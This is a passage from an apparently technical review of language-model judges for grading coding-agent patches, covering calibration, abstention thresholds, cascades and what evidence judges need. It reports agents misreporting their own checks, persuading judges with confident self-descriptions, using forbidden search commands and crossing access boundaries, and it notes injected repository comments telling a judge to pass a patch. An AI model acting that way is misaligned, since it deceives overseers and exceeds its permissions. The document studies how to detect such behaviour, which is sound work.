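| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 0.55 |

AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct patch gets a higher probability than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Newer models may do better than these.

The stated probabilities are badly calibrated, meaning they don't match how often the patches are correct. Labeled examples can fix this. Platt scaling, for instance, uses them to fit a curve that converts stated probabilities into calibrated ones. For GPT-5.2-Codex, it cut the expected calibration error, the average gap between stated probabilities and actual rates, from 0.42 to 0.01. But rescaling leaves the patches in the same order, so it can't improve the AUROC. A judge that gave every GPT-5.2-Codex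 patch a probability of 0.35 would be perfectly calibrated, but at the example costs it would reject all of them, including the 35% that are correct.

Reviewers became less overconfident when they were asked to look for bugs first. The share of wrong patches that they rated at 70% or higher fell from 72% to 45%. But GPT-5.2-Codex lowered its probabilities by about the same amount for correct and wrong patches, so it had only become more pessimistic.

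One curve for all patches may also be too crude. *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026) argues that the correctness of a code edit often depends on a few local decisions, which a single score for the whole output can miss.

### Setting a threshold on labeled data

A confidence score can be useful even if it isn't a true probability. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, developed a method called selective evaluation, in which the judge gives a verdict only if its confidence is at least λ and otherwise abstains. They use human-labeled cases to choose λ so that

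P(judge agrees with human | confidence ≥ λ) ≥ 1 − α

Here α is the highest disagreement rate the user will tolerate. Since the labeled cases are only a sample and may be unrepresentative, the user also chooses δ, the highest tolerable chance that the guarantee fails.

The search for λ starts at a high threshold, such as 0.999, and moves down in steps. At each step, software counts the labeled cases above the threshold and the disagreements among them. It calculates how likely that few disagreements or fewer would be if the true disagreement rate were α. If that probability is at most δ, the threshold passes. The search ends at the first failure, and λ is the last threshold that passed.

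Here are three steps from a made-up search with 500 labeled verdicts, with α and δ both at 0.1:

| Threshold | Verdicts above it | Disagreements | Chance of so few if the true rate were 10% | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 60 | 2 (3.3%) | 0.05 | Pass |
| 0.90 | 150 | 9 (6.0%) | 0.06 | Pass |
| 0.85 | 220 | 17 (7.7%) | 0.16 | Fail |

The search sets λ to 0.90, so the judge decides 150 of the 500 cases, a coverage of 30%. At 0.85 the observed rate is still below 10%, but chance could too easily explain it. Jung and colleagues also tested the shortcut of taking the lowest threshold with an acceptable observed rate. When GPT-4 compared summaries and the target was 90% agreement, the shortcut met it in only 47.5% of 1,000 random splits of the data.

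The fixed order of the search matters because someone who tried a hundred thresholds and kept the most convenient one that passed might well choose one that passed by luck. In the fixed search, a bad threshold can be chosen only if the first bad one in the sequence passes, and the chance of that is at most δ.

### Simulated annotators and cascades

The guarantee holds for any confidence score, but if the score is poor, the judge abstains on most cases. Jung and colleagues found that models were overconfident both in the confidence they stated and in the probability they assigned to their answers. In their alternative, called simulated annotators, they prompted the judge five times, each time with five examples of one person's choices, and averaged the resulting probabilities. Confidence is low when the simulated annotators disagree.

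When GPT-4 judged summaries, this reduced the expected calibration error from 0.196 to 0.039. Varying the prompt alone may account for most of the improvement, because the error fell to 0.079 even when the examples had random labels.

The researchers then arranged three judges in a cascade, from the cheapest to the strongest: Mistral-7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Each judge passes along the cases it isn't confident about. Its confidence threshold is set using the labeled cases that the earlier judges passed along. Each threshold gets a third of δ, so the chances of failure add up to no more than δ. The cascade's disagreement rate is a weighted average of the three judges' rates, so it stays within α if theirs do.

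| Dataset | Target agreement | Coverage | Share of verdicts from GPT-4 | Splits that met the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR (summaries) | 90% | 55.7% | 43.5% | 90.8% |
| ChatArena (chatbot answers) | 85% | 63.2% | 17.5% | 91.0% |
| Auto-J (chatbot answers) | 80% | 42.6% | 28.9% | 90.2% |

With δ at 0.1, at least 90% of splits should meet the target, and at least 90% did. Without abstention, GPT-4 agreed with people on about 78% of ChatArena cases and 63.2% of Auto-J cases. These models are long out of date, but the method doesn't depend on them. A bigger difference is that the models chose between two texts instead of grading a patch.

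On ChatArena, the cascade cost about a third less than asking GPT-4 once about every case, but only when each judge used a single prompt. With five prompts per judge, it cost 2.8 times as much as the GPT-4 baseline, while coverage rose only from 60.9% to 63.2%.

A cascade also can't catch the first judge's confident errors, because it never passes those cases on, and passing them on might not help much. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 84 confident errors by a judge model called Jev on rubric criteria. The median answer of three other language models matched Jev's wrong answer in 82 of the 84 cases under one set of conditions and in all 84 under two others. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) reported that a cascade built on these judges saved money but was barely more accurate than the best single judge. If a wrong acceptance would do serious harm, it seems safer to escalate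 to a person or run a test than to use another model.

### When confidence ranks cases badly

Selective evaluation works best if the judge is right more often when it is more confident. Jin, Tao and colleagues (2026) found in *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* that this isn't always true, even with simulated annotators. They train a small neural network to calculate the confidence score from the probabilities the judge gives when prompted with different examples.

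The network is trained on pairs of cases, one in which the judge agreed with a person and one in which it didn't. It is penalized unless it scores the agreed case higher by a certain margin. A wide margin separates the cases more clearly but is hard to achieve on noisy data, so the margin is adjusted during training. When Qwen2.5-72B judged answers from AlpacaEval, a chatbot benchmark, the new method put 27% of pairs in the wrong order, compared with 39% for simulated annotators.

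Jin and colleagues then used both kinds of score in cascades, with a target of 85% agreement and δ at 0.1. One cascade started with Llama3-8B and the other with Mistral-7B. The table shows how many of 1,000 random splits met the target:

| Dataset | Llama cascade, simulated annotators | Llama cascade, new method | Mistral cascade, simulated annotators | Mistral cascade, new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
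| AlpacaEval | 90.8% | 94.8% | 72.8% | 82.1% |
| HH-RLHF | 46.9% | 51.6% | 37.0% | 42.8% |
| Chatbot Arena | 90.2% | 92.7% | 74.0% | 77.9% |
| TL;DR | 73.6% | 79.2% | 59.0% | 64.3% |

The new method did better in all eight comparisons, but it reached the promised 90% in only two. It also needed about 3,000 extra training examples for each dataset.

Jin and colleagues attribute the original method's weakness to its assumption that disagreement falls as confidence rises. That can't be the whole explanation, because a search in a fixed order keeps the chance of choosing a bad threshold below δ however badly the scores rank the cases. Bad ranking only makes the search stop sooner, which lowers coverage. Some runs will miss the target by chance because the test sets are finite, but chance can't explain why a cascade that used the judges' plain answer probabilities met the target in 0% of splits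 on HH-RLHF. The experiments probably departed from the theorem's conditions in some other way. A team that adopts either method should set aside some labeled cases to check whether the guarantee holds in practice.

### How many labels a guarantee needs

If a judge's true error rate is 10% or more, the chance that 29 labeled verdicts in a row are all correct is at most 0.9^29, or about 0.047. So 29 verdicts without an error are enough to show, with 95% confidence, that the error rate is below 10%. If the judge makes one error, 46 verdicts are needed, and if it makes two, 61. Showing that the rate is below 5% takes 59 verdicts without an error, and showing that it is below 1% takes 299.

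These figures apply only to a threshold chosen before anyone looked at the labels. Only verdicts above the threshold count, so if the judge decides 40% of cases, people have to label about 73 patches to get 29 usable verdicts. Even a good judge can easily fail so small a test, since one that is wrong 5% of the time has only a 23% chance of getting all 29 verdicts right.

An overall error rate, like raw agreement, can hide wrong acceptances. If these do more harm than wrong rejections, people should label a separate sample of accepted patches and use it to set the acceptance threshold.

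Even then, the guarantee covers only the average across accepted patches, so a judge can meet it and still accept individual patches that the cost rule says to escalate. Suppose the judge accepts 80 patches that each have a 97% chance of being correct and 20 that each have a 65% chance. The average is just over 90%, which meets a 90% target, but at the example costs the judge should have escalated those 20.

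Errors on separate blockers add up, so a guarantee for each rubric item doesn't carry over to the whole patch. It is simpler to set the threshold using labels for each patch's final result.

### Scores and abstentions

If a judge gives low-confidence scores instead of abstaining, the average can mislead. Suppose a judge gives six patches 9 out of 10 but can't open the files it needs for four others, so it gives each of those a 5. The average is 7.4, which readers will take as a measure of all ten patches even though the judge couldn't assess four of them.

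A score of 5 also doesn't show why the judge was unsure. The judge might have found good evidence both for and against the patch, which a person should then weigh, or it might have found no evidence and need to see more of the repository. Some models score more severely than others, so a 5 doesn't mean the same thing from every judge. And a model's stated confidence can be far from its actual accuracy, as the SWE-bench Pro experiment showed.

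The case for scores is that an abstention discards information. At the example costs, a judge escalates patches with probabilities of 0.45 and 0.85 alike, but a reviewer with little time would want to know which is which. A score also lets each team apply its own costs without rerunning the judge. If a review costs 2 and a wrong acceptance costs 200 instead of 20, the threshold for acceptance rises from 0.9 to 0.99. Calibrated scores can also be averaged safely. Of 30 patches with a calibrated probability of 0.5, about 15 will be correct.

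In *SWE-RM*, Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025) trained models to score a coding agent's attempts without running tests. Two early versions were about equally good at picking the best of several attempts, but one was three times better calibrated. It consistently scored successful attempts high and failed ones low, so a user could set a reliable threshold, while the other version's scores for good and bad attempts overlapped. Calibration also improved with more training data. A model trained on only 500 examples had an expected calibration error of 0.481, about seven times that of one trained on 100,000. The training labels came from test results, which are much cheaper than human labels.

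A score can help even without calibration if it ranks patches well. Cambronero, Tufano and colleagues (2025), in *Abstain and Validate*, tested a judge on patches for 174 bugs that people had reported at Google. The judge gave a yes/no verdict, and the researchers calculated a score from the probabilities of the words in its response. They compared the success rates of patches that had already passed build and regression checks:

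| Patches kept | Success rate |
|---|---|
| All | 14% |
| Those with a "yes" verdict | 16% |
| Those at or above the 75th percentile by score | 21% |
| Those at or above the 90th percentile by score | 29% |

The stricter settings also leave fewer bugs with any patch to review. The researchers combined the judge with an earlier filter that skipped bugs the agent seemed unlikely to fix. The success rate rose from 11% with no filtering to 53% at the strictest setting, but only 12 of the 174 bugs remained. None of these thresholds came with a statistical guarantee.

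*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes RADAR, a system in which one model estimates the risk that a diff will cause a production incident and a language model reviews the code. Each organization at Meta can choose its own risk threshold. The reviewer can approve a diff only if its confidence is at least 8 out of 10 and it classifies every change as a safe type. Other diffs go to people. After Meta relaxed the risk threshold from the safest 25% of diffs to the safest 50%, RADAR approved 60% of eligible diffs.

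Developers reverted RADAR-reviewed diffs at a third of the rate of other diffs. But RADAR handles only diffs that Meta has already selected as low-risk, so the comparison doesn't show how accurate the reviewer is. The paper also gives no approval or revert rates from before the change to a looser threshold, so it's hard to tell what harm the change did.

A judge can record a score even when it abstains, and selective evaluation needs that score. The score is useful for ordering the review queue and changing the threshold later. The abstention means that the judge reached no verdict, so the score should stay out of any average unless labeled data show that the scores are calibrated.

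### Reporting results with abstentions

Suppose a judge reviews 200 patches, passing 120, failing 50 and abstaining on 30. The pass rate is 60% (120 of 200) if all 30 undecided patches are bad, and 75% (150 of 200) if they are all good. Without further information, and assuming the judge's verdicts are right, the pass rate could be anywhere between these bounds.

The pass rate among the 170 decided patches is 70.6%. This is an unbiased estimate for all 200 only if abstentions are unrelated to quality, which is unlikely when judges tend to abstain on difficult patches. For example, if 40% of the 30 undecided patches were correct, the true rate would be 66%.

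Using the judge's stated probabilities for the 30 patches could make the estimate worse. Suppose the judge gave them an average probability of 73% of being correct, but only 35% were, as with GPT-5.2-Codex above. The estimated pass rate would be 71%, while the true rate would be about 65%. Having people review the 30 patches, or a random sample of them, would be better.

Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, give an example of this kind of reporting, although their judges graded benchmark tests, not patches. Two models rated from 1 to 4 how far each task's tests went beyond its description. Aggarwal and Hu flagged a task if both models gave it at least a 3, and marked it as uncertain if the ratings differed by two points or more. They flagged 117 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks and marked 57 others as uncertain. Because they reported the two groups separately, readers can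 calculate that 23% of tasks have this fault if none of the uncertain ones do, and 35% if all of them do.

A report should also give the reason for each abstention, because different causes need different remedies:

| Cause | Example from the `fetch()` task | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Missing evidence | The diff doesn't show other callers of `session.get()` | Give the judge the repository and ask again |
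| Ambiguous item | "Handles timeouts sensibly" | Rewrite the item and regrade every patch |
| Malformed output | The response breaks off before the verdict | Run the judge again |

*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) offers a procedure with two thresholds for cases where evidence is missing. If the judge isn't confident, it retrieves more evidence and tries again, and it abstains only if it is still unsure. The error guarantee covers both steps, though the experiments used factual questions.

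Neither more evidence nor a stronger judge will settle an ambiguous item, and people may disagree about it too. Jung and colleagues' cascade tended to abstain on items where people agreed less, and 14 of the Google judge's 22 wrong acceptances were on patches that the human raters had initially disagreed about.

Malformed output is a technical failure, not an opinion about the patch, so it shouldn't count as an abstention or a rejection. If retries don't help, the report should list these cases separately. They may still be related to quality, for instance if very long diffs cause most of them. An outage can cause many more missing verdicts. Li (2026) planned to compare four judges in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, but a provider stopped returning one model's verdicts, so the main analysis used the other three.

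### Limits of the guarantees

The guarantees assume that new cases resemble the labeled ones. Small differences may do little harm. When Jung and colleagues set their thresholds on answers from some chatbots and tested them on answers from others, the cascade still met its 85% target in 91% of splits, although coverage fell to 55.4%. But a preregistered test on new data in *The Judge Knows When It Knows* shows that the gains from abstention can easily fail to carry over.

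Coding agents change often, and the mistakes in their patches change with them. Li studied 35 versions of one agent on 250 SWE-bench Verified tasks and found that judges accepted more of the failed patches when a more capable agent had written them. A correction based on an older agent can therefore mislead.

Suppose a judge accepts 90% of an old agent's correct patches and 30% of its wrong ones. If it accepts a share q of a new agent's patches, the usual corrected estimate of the new agent's pass rate is (q − 0.30) / (0.90 − 0.30). Suppose also that both agents solve 60% of tasks, but the new agent's wrong patches are more convincing and the judge accepts 40% of them. The judge then accepts 70% of the new agent's patches, and the formula gives a pass rate of 66.7%, which is 6.7 points too high. The uncorrected acceptance rates are 66% for the old agent and 70% for the new one, a false gain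 of only 4 points.

In Li's data, reusing the old version's error rates increased the average error in comparisons from 3.8 to 19.5 points. Some of that is noise, because the formula also magnifies sampling error. Li recommends having people or tests check a sample of each new version's patches.

The guarantees also cover only agreement with the labels, and the labels may be wrong. If the judge agrees with people on 90% of patches and people grade 90% of patches correctly, the judge's accuracy could be anywhere from 80% to 100%. If the labels come from tests, the guarantees cover only whether the judge predicts the test results, including any that wrongly fail a valid patch.

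No published study appears to have tested a conformal method, or any other form of abstention with a statistical guarantee, on a judge of patches. Conformal methods use labeled cases to limit error rates without assuming a particular distribution. *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026) extends the guarantee from two candidates to several, which could suit an agent that must choose one of ten attempts. However, the guarantee still concerns agreement with human preferences.

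Work on code has focused on the models that write it. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM-based Code Generation* (2026) applies conformal prediction to code generation. *Task Abstention for Large Language Models in Code Generation* (2026) gives a rule, with a guarantee, for when a model should decline a programming task. That guarantee, too, requires new tasks to resemble the labeled ones. Performance did not drop significantly when the researchers set the rule on MBPP, a collection of short Python problems, and tested it on HumanEval, a similar collection. But patches from different coding agents may differ much more than these two collections do.

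## Experiments on how much evidence the judge needs

When the diff doesn't settle a rubric item, a judge can abstain or look for more evidence. Suppose the user in the `fetch()` task has also forbidden the agent to install packages. Each further kind of evidence lets the judge decide something new:

| Evidence | What the judge can now decide | Main cost | New errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diff alone | Does the request receive the caller's timeout? | One model call | Overlooking what the patch left out |
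| Read access to the repository | Does any other caller of `session.get()` drop a timeout? | Dozens of steps | Stopping the search too early, or guessing what unopened code does |
| Running code and tests | Does the new test fail on the old code? | A working copy of the program and its dependencies | Trusting a weak or faulty test |
| The record of the agent's session | Did the agent install a package? | Long logs to read | Taking the agent's claims for results |

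### The diff alone

Judging from the diff is cheap, and it works on old code that nobody can run any more. Faros, a company that helps businesses choose between coding models, uses it for that reason and has published figures for its own system. Its judge receives the task, the diff and a weighted yes/no rubric, but not the name of the model that wrote the patch. On 545 patches from SWE-bench Verified, the judge gave an average score of 0.79 to those that passed the tests and 0.54 to those that failed. For patches to the same task, the AUROC ranged from 0.75 to 0.86, depending on the repository.

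Scores from repeated runs usually differed by only about 0.02, but a judge can make the same mistake every time. The reference patches, which are accepted human fixes, averaged 0.80 out of 1. Faros acknowledges that its judge can miss failures that appear only when the code runs. Its rubrics also draw on the repository, so the judge gets some information from outside the diff.

A judge that sees only the diff tends to be lenient. In *Groundability, Not Scale Alone*, the reviewers that missed most omissions accepted nearly every patch, so they also rejected almost no correct ones.

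### Reading the repository

One attempt to fix how Django prints two-digit years used the expression `format(self.data.year, "04d")[-2:]`. This crashes because the file defines its own `format()`, which expects a date, not a number. The expression would work with Python's built-in `format()`, so a judge has to open the file to see the error.

Ugare and Chandra (2026), in *Agentic Code Reasoning*, give this example and measure how much such access helps. They took 200 patches by one coding agent, half of them correct, and asked a judge whether each would produce the same test results as the reference patch:

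| What the judge had | Sonnet 4.5 accuracy | Opus 4.5 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The task and both patches | 80.0% | 86.0% |
| The same, plus the full text of the changed files | 82.0% | 87.5% |
| The repository to explore | 84.5% | 87.0% |
| The repository, plus a form to fill in with evidence | 91.5% | 93.0% |

Exploration alone raised Opus 4.5's score by one point, or two patches out of 200. The form, which required the judge to state what each patch changed and trace what each test would do before giving a verdict, added six more points. It also nearly doubled the number of steps the judge took, from about 20 to 38. The exploring judges could read, but not run, the tests that decided the right answer. A judge of new work usually doesn't have such tests.

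Ugare and Chandra didn't test the form without repository access on these patches, so it's unclear how much of the gain depends on exploring the repository. In a separate experiment on locating bugs in Java programs, the form helped judges with and without exploration. The form also required more than citations, so the results don't show what citing lines alone would achieve.

Most of the remaining errors happened because the judge didn't read far enough. It stopped tracing a path partway, or guessed what a library function did from its name. In other cases it noticed a real difference between the patches but wrongly dismissed it. On a question about another repository, it traced five functions carefully but missed later code that already handled the problem, and gave a confident wrong answer.

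Zeng, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Dockerless*, trained a small judge to plan its search. The judge receives the issue, the reference patch and the agent's patch, and writes questions such as where the fix should take effect and what else could break. A separate agent answers each question using read-only search commands. On patches for SWE-bench Verified, the judge's AUROC rose from 0.783 with no questions to 0.810 with four, but was lower with six (0.796) and eight (0.803). GPT-5.4, judging without exploration or special training, reached 0.759. The trained judge scored higher than that even with no questions, so exploration explains only part of its lead. Each verdict took about three minutes, while the coding agent averaged 38 minutes per patch.

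Giving a judge more code in advance may not help. *SWE-PRBench* (Kumar, 2026) tested eight models on 350 human-reviewed pull requests. Every model did better with a prompt of about 2,000 tokens containing the diff and a summary than with a 2,500-token prompt that added test signatures and other context. Kumar suggests that longer prompts dilute the model's attention, but the difference was only about 500 tokens, so the kind of material added may matter more than the amount. *AACR-Bench* (2026) found that automatic retrieval often selected code unrelated to the problem, so the reviewer could catch only what was already visible in the diff. An agent that searches as questions arise is less likely to retrieve unrelated code.

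### Putting the repository into the rubric

A judge with 16 patches for one task would have to explore the same repository 16 times. Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents*, had an agent explore it once and write a rubric from what it found. The researchers, who work at Scale AI, used Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the rubric writer. It could search and read the code, but had no access to the hidden tests, the reference patch or the project's history. Its rubrics had four categories of items:

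| Category | Items | What they check |
|---|---|---|
| File change | 4–8 | The edits are in the right place and no larger than the fix needs |
| Spec alignment | 3–6 | The patch meets the requirements in the issue |
| Integrity | 3–6 | The patch doesn't weaken tests, break public interfaces or add needless dependencies |
| Runtime | 3–6 | The code should behave as intended when it runs, judging from its text |

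Each rubric item had a weight of 1, 2 or 3. A separate judge, GPT-5, read the issue, the patch and the rubric and answered yes or no to each item without running anything. A patch's score was the weight of the items it met, divided by the total weight. No item, even one marked "must-have", was a blocker.

To test the scores, the researchers had two Qwen models attempt all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks 16 times each. For each task they picked the attempt with the highest score and checked whether it passed the benchmark's tests. This is a best-of-K design, with K equal to 16. They compared the rubric with other ways of picking an attempt:

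| How the attempt was picked | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-Coder |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 22.6% | 39.6% |
| Closest to the other 15 attempts | 33.2% | 47.6% |
| A judge scores each patch directly | 37.1% | 50.2% |
| An agent explores and writes tests | 33.6% | 49.0% |
| An agent explores and writes its own fix; a judge scores similarity to it | 35.0% | 49.6% |
| An agent explores and writes a rubric | 40.6% | 54.2% |
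| Perfect choice | 51.4% | 65.6% |

The rubric beat the next best method by 3.5 points for one model and 4.0 for the other, or about 18 and 20 tasks out of 500. It was also cheaper than the other methods that explored the repository. Writing a rubric cost about $0.25 and grading a patch $0.003, which comes to $0.29 for 16 attempts. Writing and running tests cost $0.52.

When Sonnet wrote the rubric from the issue text alone, results fell by 4.0 points for Qwen3-32B and 1.4 for Qwen3-Coder. This removed the whole advantage over direct scoring for Qwen3-32B but only about a third of it for Qwen3-Coder, so breaking the judgment into items probably helped too.

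Repository access made the rubric items more specific. For a bug in SymPy's parser, the patch should target the code for relational operators under the rubric written without access, and should add a `visit_Compare` method to the `EvaluateFalseTransformer` class under the one written with access. A judge can check the second item against a diff immediately, but a correct patch might handle comparisons somewhere else.

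The researchers asked GPT-5 to classify rubric verdicts on 100 tasks as useful or not. Where the rubric and the tests agreed about a patch, GPT-5 called 78% of the verdicts useful. Where a patch passed the tests but scored below 0.7 on the rubric, it called 54% of the failed items useful, often because the patch had missed the root cause or an unusual case. Of the other 46%, some insisted on one way of making the fix, some repeated another item, and some contradicted the issue or the reference patch. One Django rubric required the changes to stay between lines 1218 and 1230 of a file.

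GPT-5 had also been the judge, and no person seems to have checked its classification, so these shares are rough. The useful objections could still be important. In one case, Matplotlib, a Python plotting library, crashed when a user saved a figure with a small inset plot. An agent stopped the crash by reporting the inset's size as zero. The patch passed the tests, but Matplotlib would ignore the inset when it laid out the figure. The patch failed a rubric item about preserving the inset's position and size.

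The choice of rubric writer mattered more than the choice of judge. With Sonnet's rubrics, replacing GPT-5 at its highest reasoning setting with the cheaper GPT-5-mini lowered the Qwen3-Coder result only from 55.0% to 52.6%. With Qwen3-32B writing the rubrics, the result fell to about 43%. A team with a limited budget should therefore spend it on the rubric first.

### Running code

*R2E-Gym* (Jain, Singh and colleagues, 2025) compared a verifier that ran code with one that only read text. The first ran the project's existing tests and new tests that an agent wrote for each bug. The second, a trained model, read the task, the patch and the coding agent's session and predicted whether the patch was correct. Each verifier chose among 26 attempts at every SWE-bench Verified task, and at least one attempt was correct in 64.4% of tasks.

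The verifier that ran code chose a correct patch in 43.7% of tasks, the one that read without running code did so in 42.8%, and the two combined did so in 51.0%. These models are old, but the reasons combining them helped probably still apply.

Tests often leave patches tied. On most tasks, fewer than a fifth of the generated tests distinguished the best-ranked correct patches from the best-ranked wrong ones. Some tests were harmful because they failed correct patches and passed wrong ones. The reading verifier scored patches more finely, but the agent's remarks could mislead it.

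The combined method kept only the patches that the reading verifier ranked highest, then ordered them by the number of tests they passed, using the reading score to break ties. Discarding the low-ranked patches first raised the result from 49.8% to 51.0%, perhaps because it left fewer wrong patches that harmful tests could move up the ranking. More than half of the total gain came from the project's existing tests. Adding only those tests to the reading verifier raised its result to 47.4%. Raghavendra and colleagues also found that rubrics and generated tests worked better together than separately.

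A test can expose a mistake that is visible in the diff but easy to overlook. In an example from *Groundability, Not Scale Alone*, a patch had to make a Django search option reject anything except `True` or `False`. The agent added the check `self.rhs not in (True, False)` and a test of its own. But Python treats 1 as equal to `True`, so the option still accepted 1, which a single call with that value would have shown.

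The same study kept the reviewers the same and changed their evidence. Given an organized list of changes, requirements and possible omissions, none of it checked by running code, GPT-4.1 rejected 91% of wrong patches in a small design set, but also 86% of correct ones. With the official test results, five of the six reviewers were better at both rejecting wrong patches and accepting correct ones than with the unchecked list, and two made no errors on 122 patches. However, those same tests had determined which patches counted as correct, so the reviewers had in effect received the answer.

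Without the official tests, the researchers used automatic error checks and tests written by a model. They kept a generated test only if it failed on the unpatched code. On 121 patches by GPT-5.4, the system rejected 76% of the wrong patches and 66% of the correct ones. On 59 patches by Gemini, it rejected 80% and 67%. Most false alarms occurred when the automatic checks were inconclusive and the reviewer had to decide. Running code therefore helps only if the tests can show whether the patch is correct.

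It also requires an environment with the right versions of every dependency. Zeng and colleagues point out that private and older projects often lack one, and that automated tools can build one for only some repositories.

### Judges with their own tools

A judge that collects its own evidence is a kind of coding agent with a different task. Promptfoo, an evaluation tool for developers, documents a current example in *Agent Rubric*. The user writes a requirement in ordinary language and selects a coding agent, such as OpenAI's Codex or Anthropic's Claude agent, as the judge. The judge returns a pass or fail, a score and a reason. The result also includes the judge's tool calls, so a person can see which files it opened, but the result format has no separate verdict for abstention.

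By default, the judge works in an empty temporary folder with read-only access, so it has tools but none of the project's files. The user must point it to the right folder before it can inspect a patch. The judge can also work in the folder as the coding agent left it, which includes files that a diff might omit.

Giving the judge tools creates two new risks. A comment in the repository could contain an instruction to pass the patch, so Promptfoo's default prompt tells the judge to treat everything it reads as evidence, not as instructions. The judge could also change the files it is grading or affect systems outside the project. Promptfoo recommends read-only access where possible and a disposable environment otherwise. The Claude 5.5 reviewers in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) could run test suites, and a judge that does so will often need a disposable environment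 because many test suites write temporary files.

### What only the session record shows

Some requirements concern how the agent works, and a correct diff may not reveal that the agent broke them. Braintrust, a company that sells evaluation software, describes an experiment in *Behavior scoring vs output scoring for coding agents* (2026). The agent had to find code with a search tool that matches text by meaning, and was not allowed to use ordinary search commands such as `grep` and `find`. On one Django task, it used the approved tool 26 times but also ran eight `grep` commands and two `find` commands. Its patch passed the tests but did not show how the agent had found the code. When only a written instruction restrained the agent, it followed the rule on 23 of 30 tasks.

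The judge that read the session logs made new kinds of mistakes. In one set of runs, a safeguard had blocked every forbidden command, but the judge counted the blocked attempts as violations and rated only 53% of the runs as compliant. In another run, it identified three permitted uses of `grep` but missed a fourth use, which broke the rule.

Comparing the judge with a program didn't reveal errors that both made. An early version of the program flagged nine runs, seven of them wrongly, mainly because the agent had used `grep` to filter its own test output. The judge made the same mistake on five of those seven, and Braintrust noticed only by reading the logs. After the company wrote down how to treat borderline cases, the judge and the program agreed on 89 of 90 runs.

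A program is the better choice for enforcing a rule about exact commands, and it can stop a violation before it causes damage. *ContextCov* (2026) describes a tool that reads a project's instructions and blocks an agent from running commands they forbid, such as `npm run compile`.

Other rules depend on the situation. *ScopeBench* (2026) counted 558 cases in which agents crossed a boundary, for example by contacting a forbidden computer or using the wrong account. Checking the work the agents handed in missed 331 of them. Searching the logs for the secret value the agent was after would have caught only 46 of those 331, and the other 285 needed a judge to read the session. The judge in *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) uses execution logs to look for needless package installations, changed system settings and wasted resources, such as those used by endless loops.

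Some procedural rules are too trivial to be blockers. In *Willful Disobedience* (2026), 48 of 58 customer-service sessions with a perfect outcome broke at least one procedural rule, but the most common violation across all the sessions was writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same message.

A judge without the session record should abstain on items about how the agent worked. *trajectory-judge* (2026) tested a judge that saw only a customer's request and the agent's final answer. The judge had a false alarm rate of 33%, even though its instructions said not to treat an unverifiable step as evidence of a fault.

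### Hiding the agent's own account

The session record also contains the agent's description of its work, which can be wrong. In *AgentLens* (2026), at least 10 of 32 session reviews reported problems with how agents had checked their work. Some agents claimed that every check had passed when some had failed or the necessary tools were missing.

Such claims can influence a judge. In *Gaming the Judge* (2026), web-browsing agents that described their work more confidently received much better verdicts than the others, although they succeeded about as often. For this reason, Raghavendra and colleagues withheld the session from every judge they compared.

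The evidence on patches is more mixed. Jain and colleagues found that their reading verifier had given unusual weight to remarks such as "Great! The fix works." when it accepted a wrong SymPy patch. Yet when they trained a verifier on patches alone, its success at choosing among 26 attempts fell from 42.8% to 37.6%. All the attempts came from one model, so the verifier may have learned which of that model's remarks tended to accompany success, and another agent might make the same remarks when it fails.

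Untrained judges benefited less from the full record. None of the six reviewers in *Groundability, Not Scale Alone* achieved its best balance of errors with the full record, and one caught only 17% of omissions.

*Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory* (Luo, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct comparison. Its reviewers always had the diff and the repository, and in some conditions they also had the session record. A model had identified 882 problems in the 339 test patches by comparing the patches with reference solutions. Adding the full record raised the share of these problems that reviewers found from 23.0% to 25.9%, but it helped in only four of six setups.

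Selecting or organizing the record worked better, and the reviewers found between 27.1% and 30.4% of the problems. The best version linked points in the record to their evidence. With a simpler version based on the agent's messages, the reviewers found 29.0% and used fewer tokens. These figures count only the problems found, so they don't show whether the reviewers also made more false complaints.

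A false message from an agent could still help the reviewer by showing what to test. One agent gave cattrs, a Python library, a new way of converting data and wrote that it would still use any custom conversion function a developer had registered. The reviewer tested this with a function that always returned 999. The new code returned 1, so it had ignored the function.

This suggests treating the agent's claims as things to check and never as support for a verdict. One judge could grade the code from the diff, the repository and test results, and only after that read the agent's messages to find claims to test. A second judge could grade the process from the commands and their output, with the agent's commentary removed. The second judge's instructions could include a rule from *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026), which told judges to distinguish tests the agent had planned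 from tests it had run.

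## Judges tested on patches known to be wrong

To measure false success, researchers need patches they already know are wrong. Patches that fail a benchmark's own tests are easy to collect, but a team that can run those tests doesn't need a judge to catch them. A judge is most useful for catching wrong patches that pass those tests, and finding these takes stricter tests.

### How stricter tests find wrong patches

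*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-stage method for adding tests to SWE-bench Verified. In the first stage, GPT-5 reads the issue, the reference patch and the original tests, and writes new tests. It then rewrites any test that depends on an incidental detail of the reference patch, such as the wording of an error message. Next, software finds the lines in the same function or class that affect the changed lines or depend on them, and GPT-5 writes further tests for any that no test has run.

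A test can run a faulty line and still pass, so the second stage checks the tests. GPT-5 writes slightly faulty versions of the reference patch, called mutants, that still pass the original tests. In Astropy, a Python library for astronomy, the reference patch treats the word "NO" as missing data regardless of capitalization. One mutant recognizes only "NO" and "no", so it mishandles "No". Language models vote on whether each mutant behaves differently from the reference patch. If a faulty mutant passes all the tests so far, GPT-5 adds a test that it fails. If a harmless mutant fails any tests, GPT-5 loosens them.

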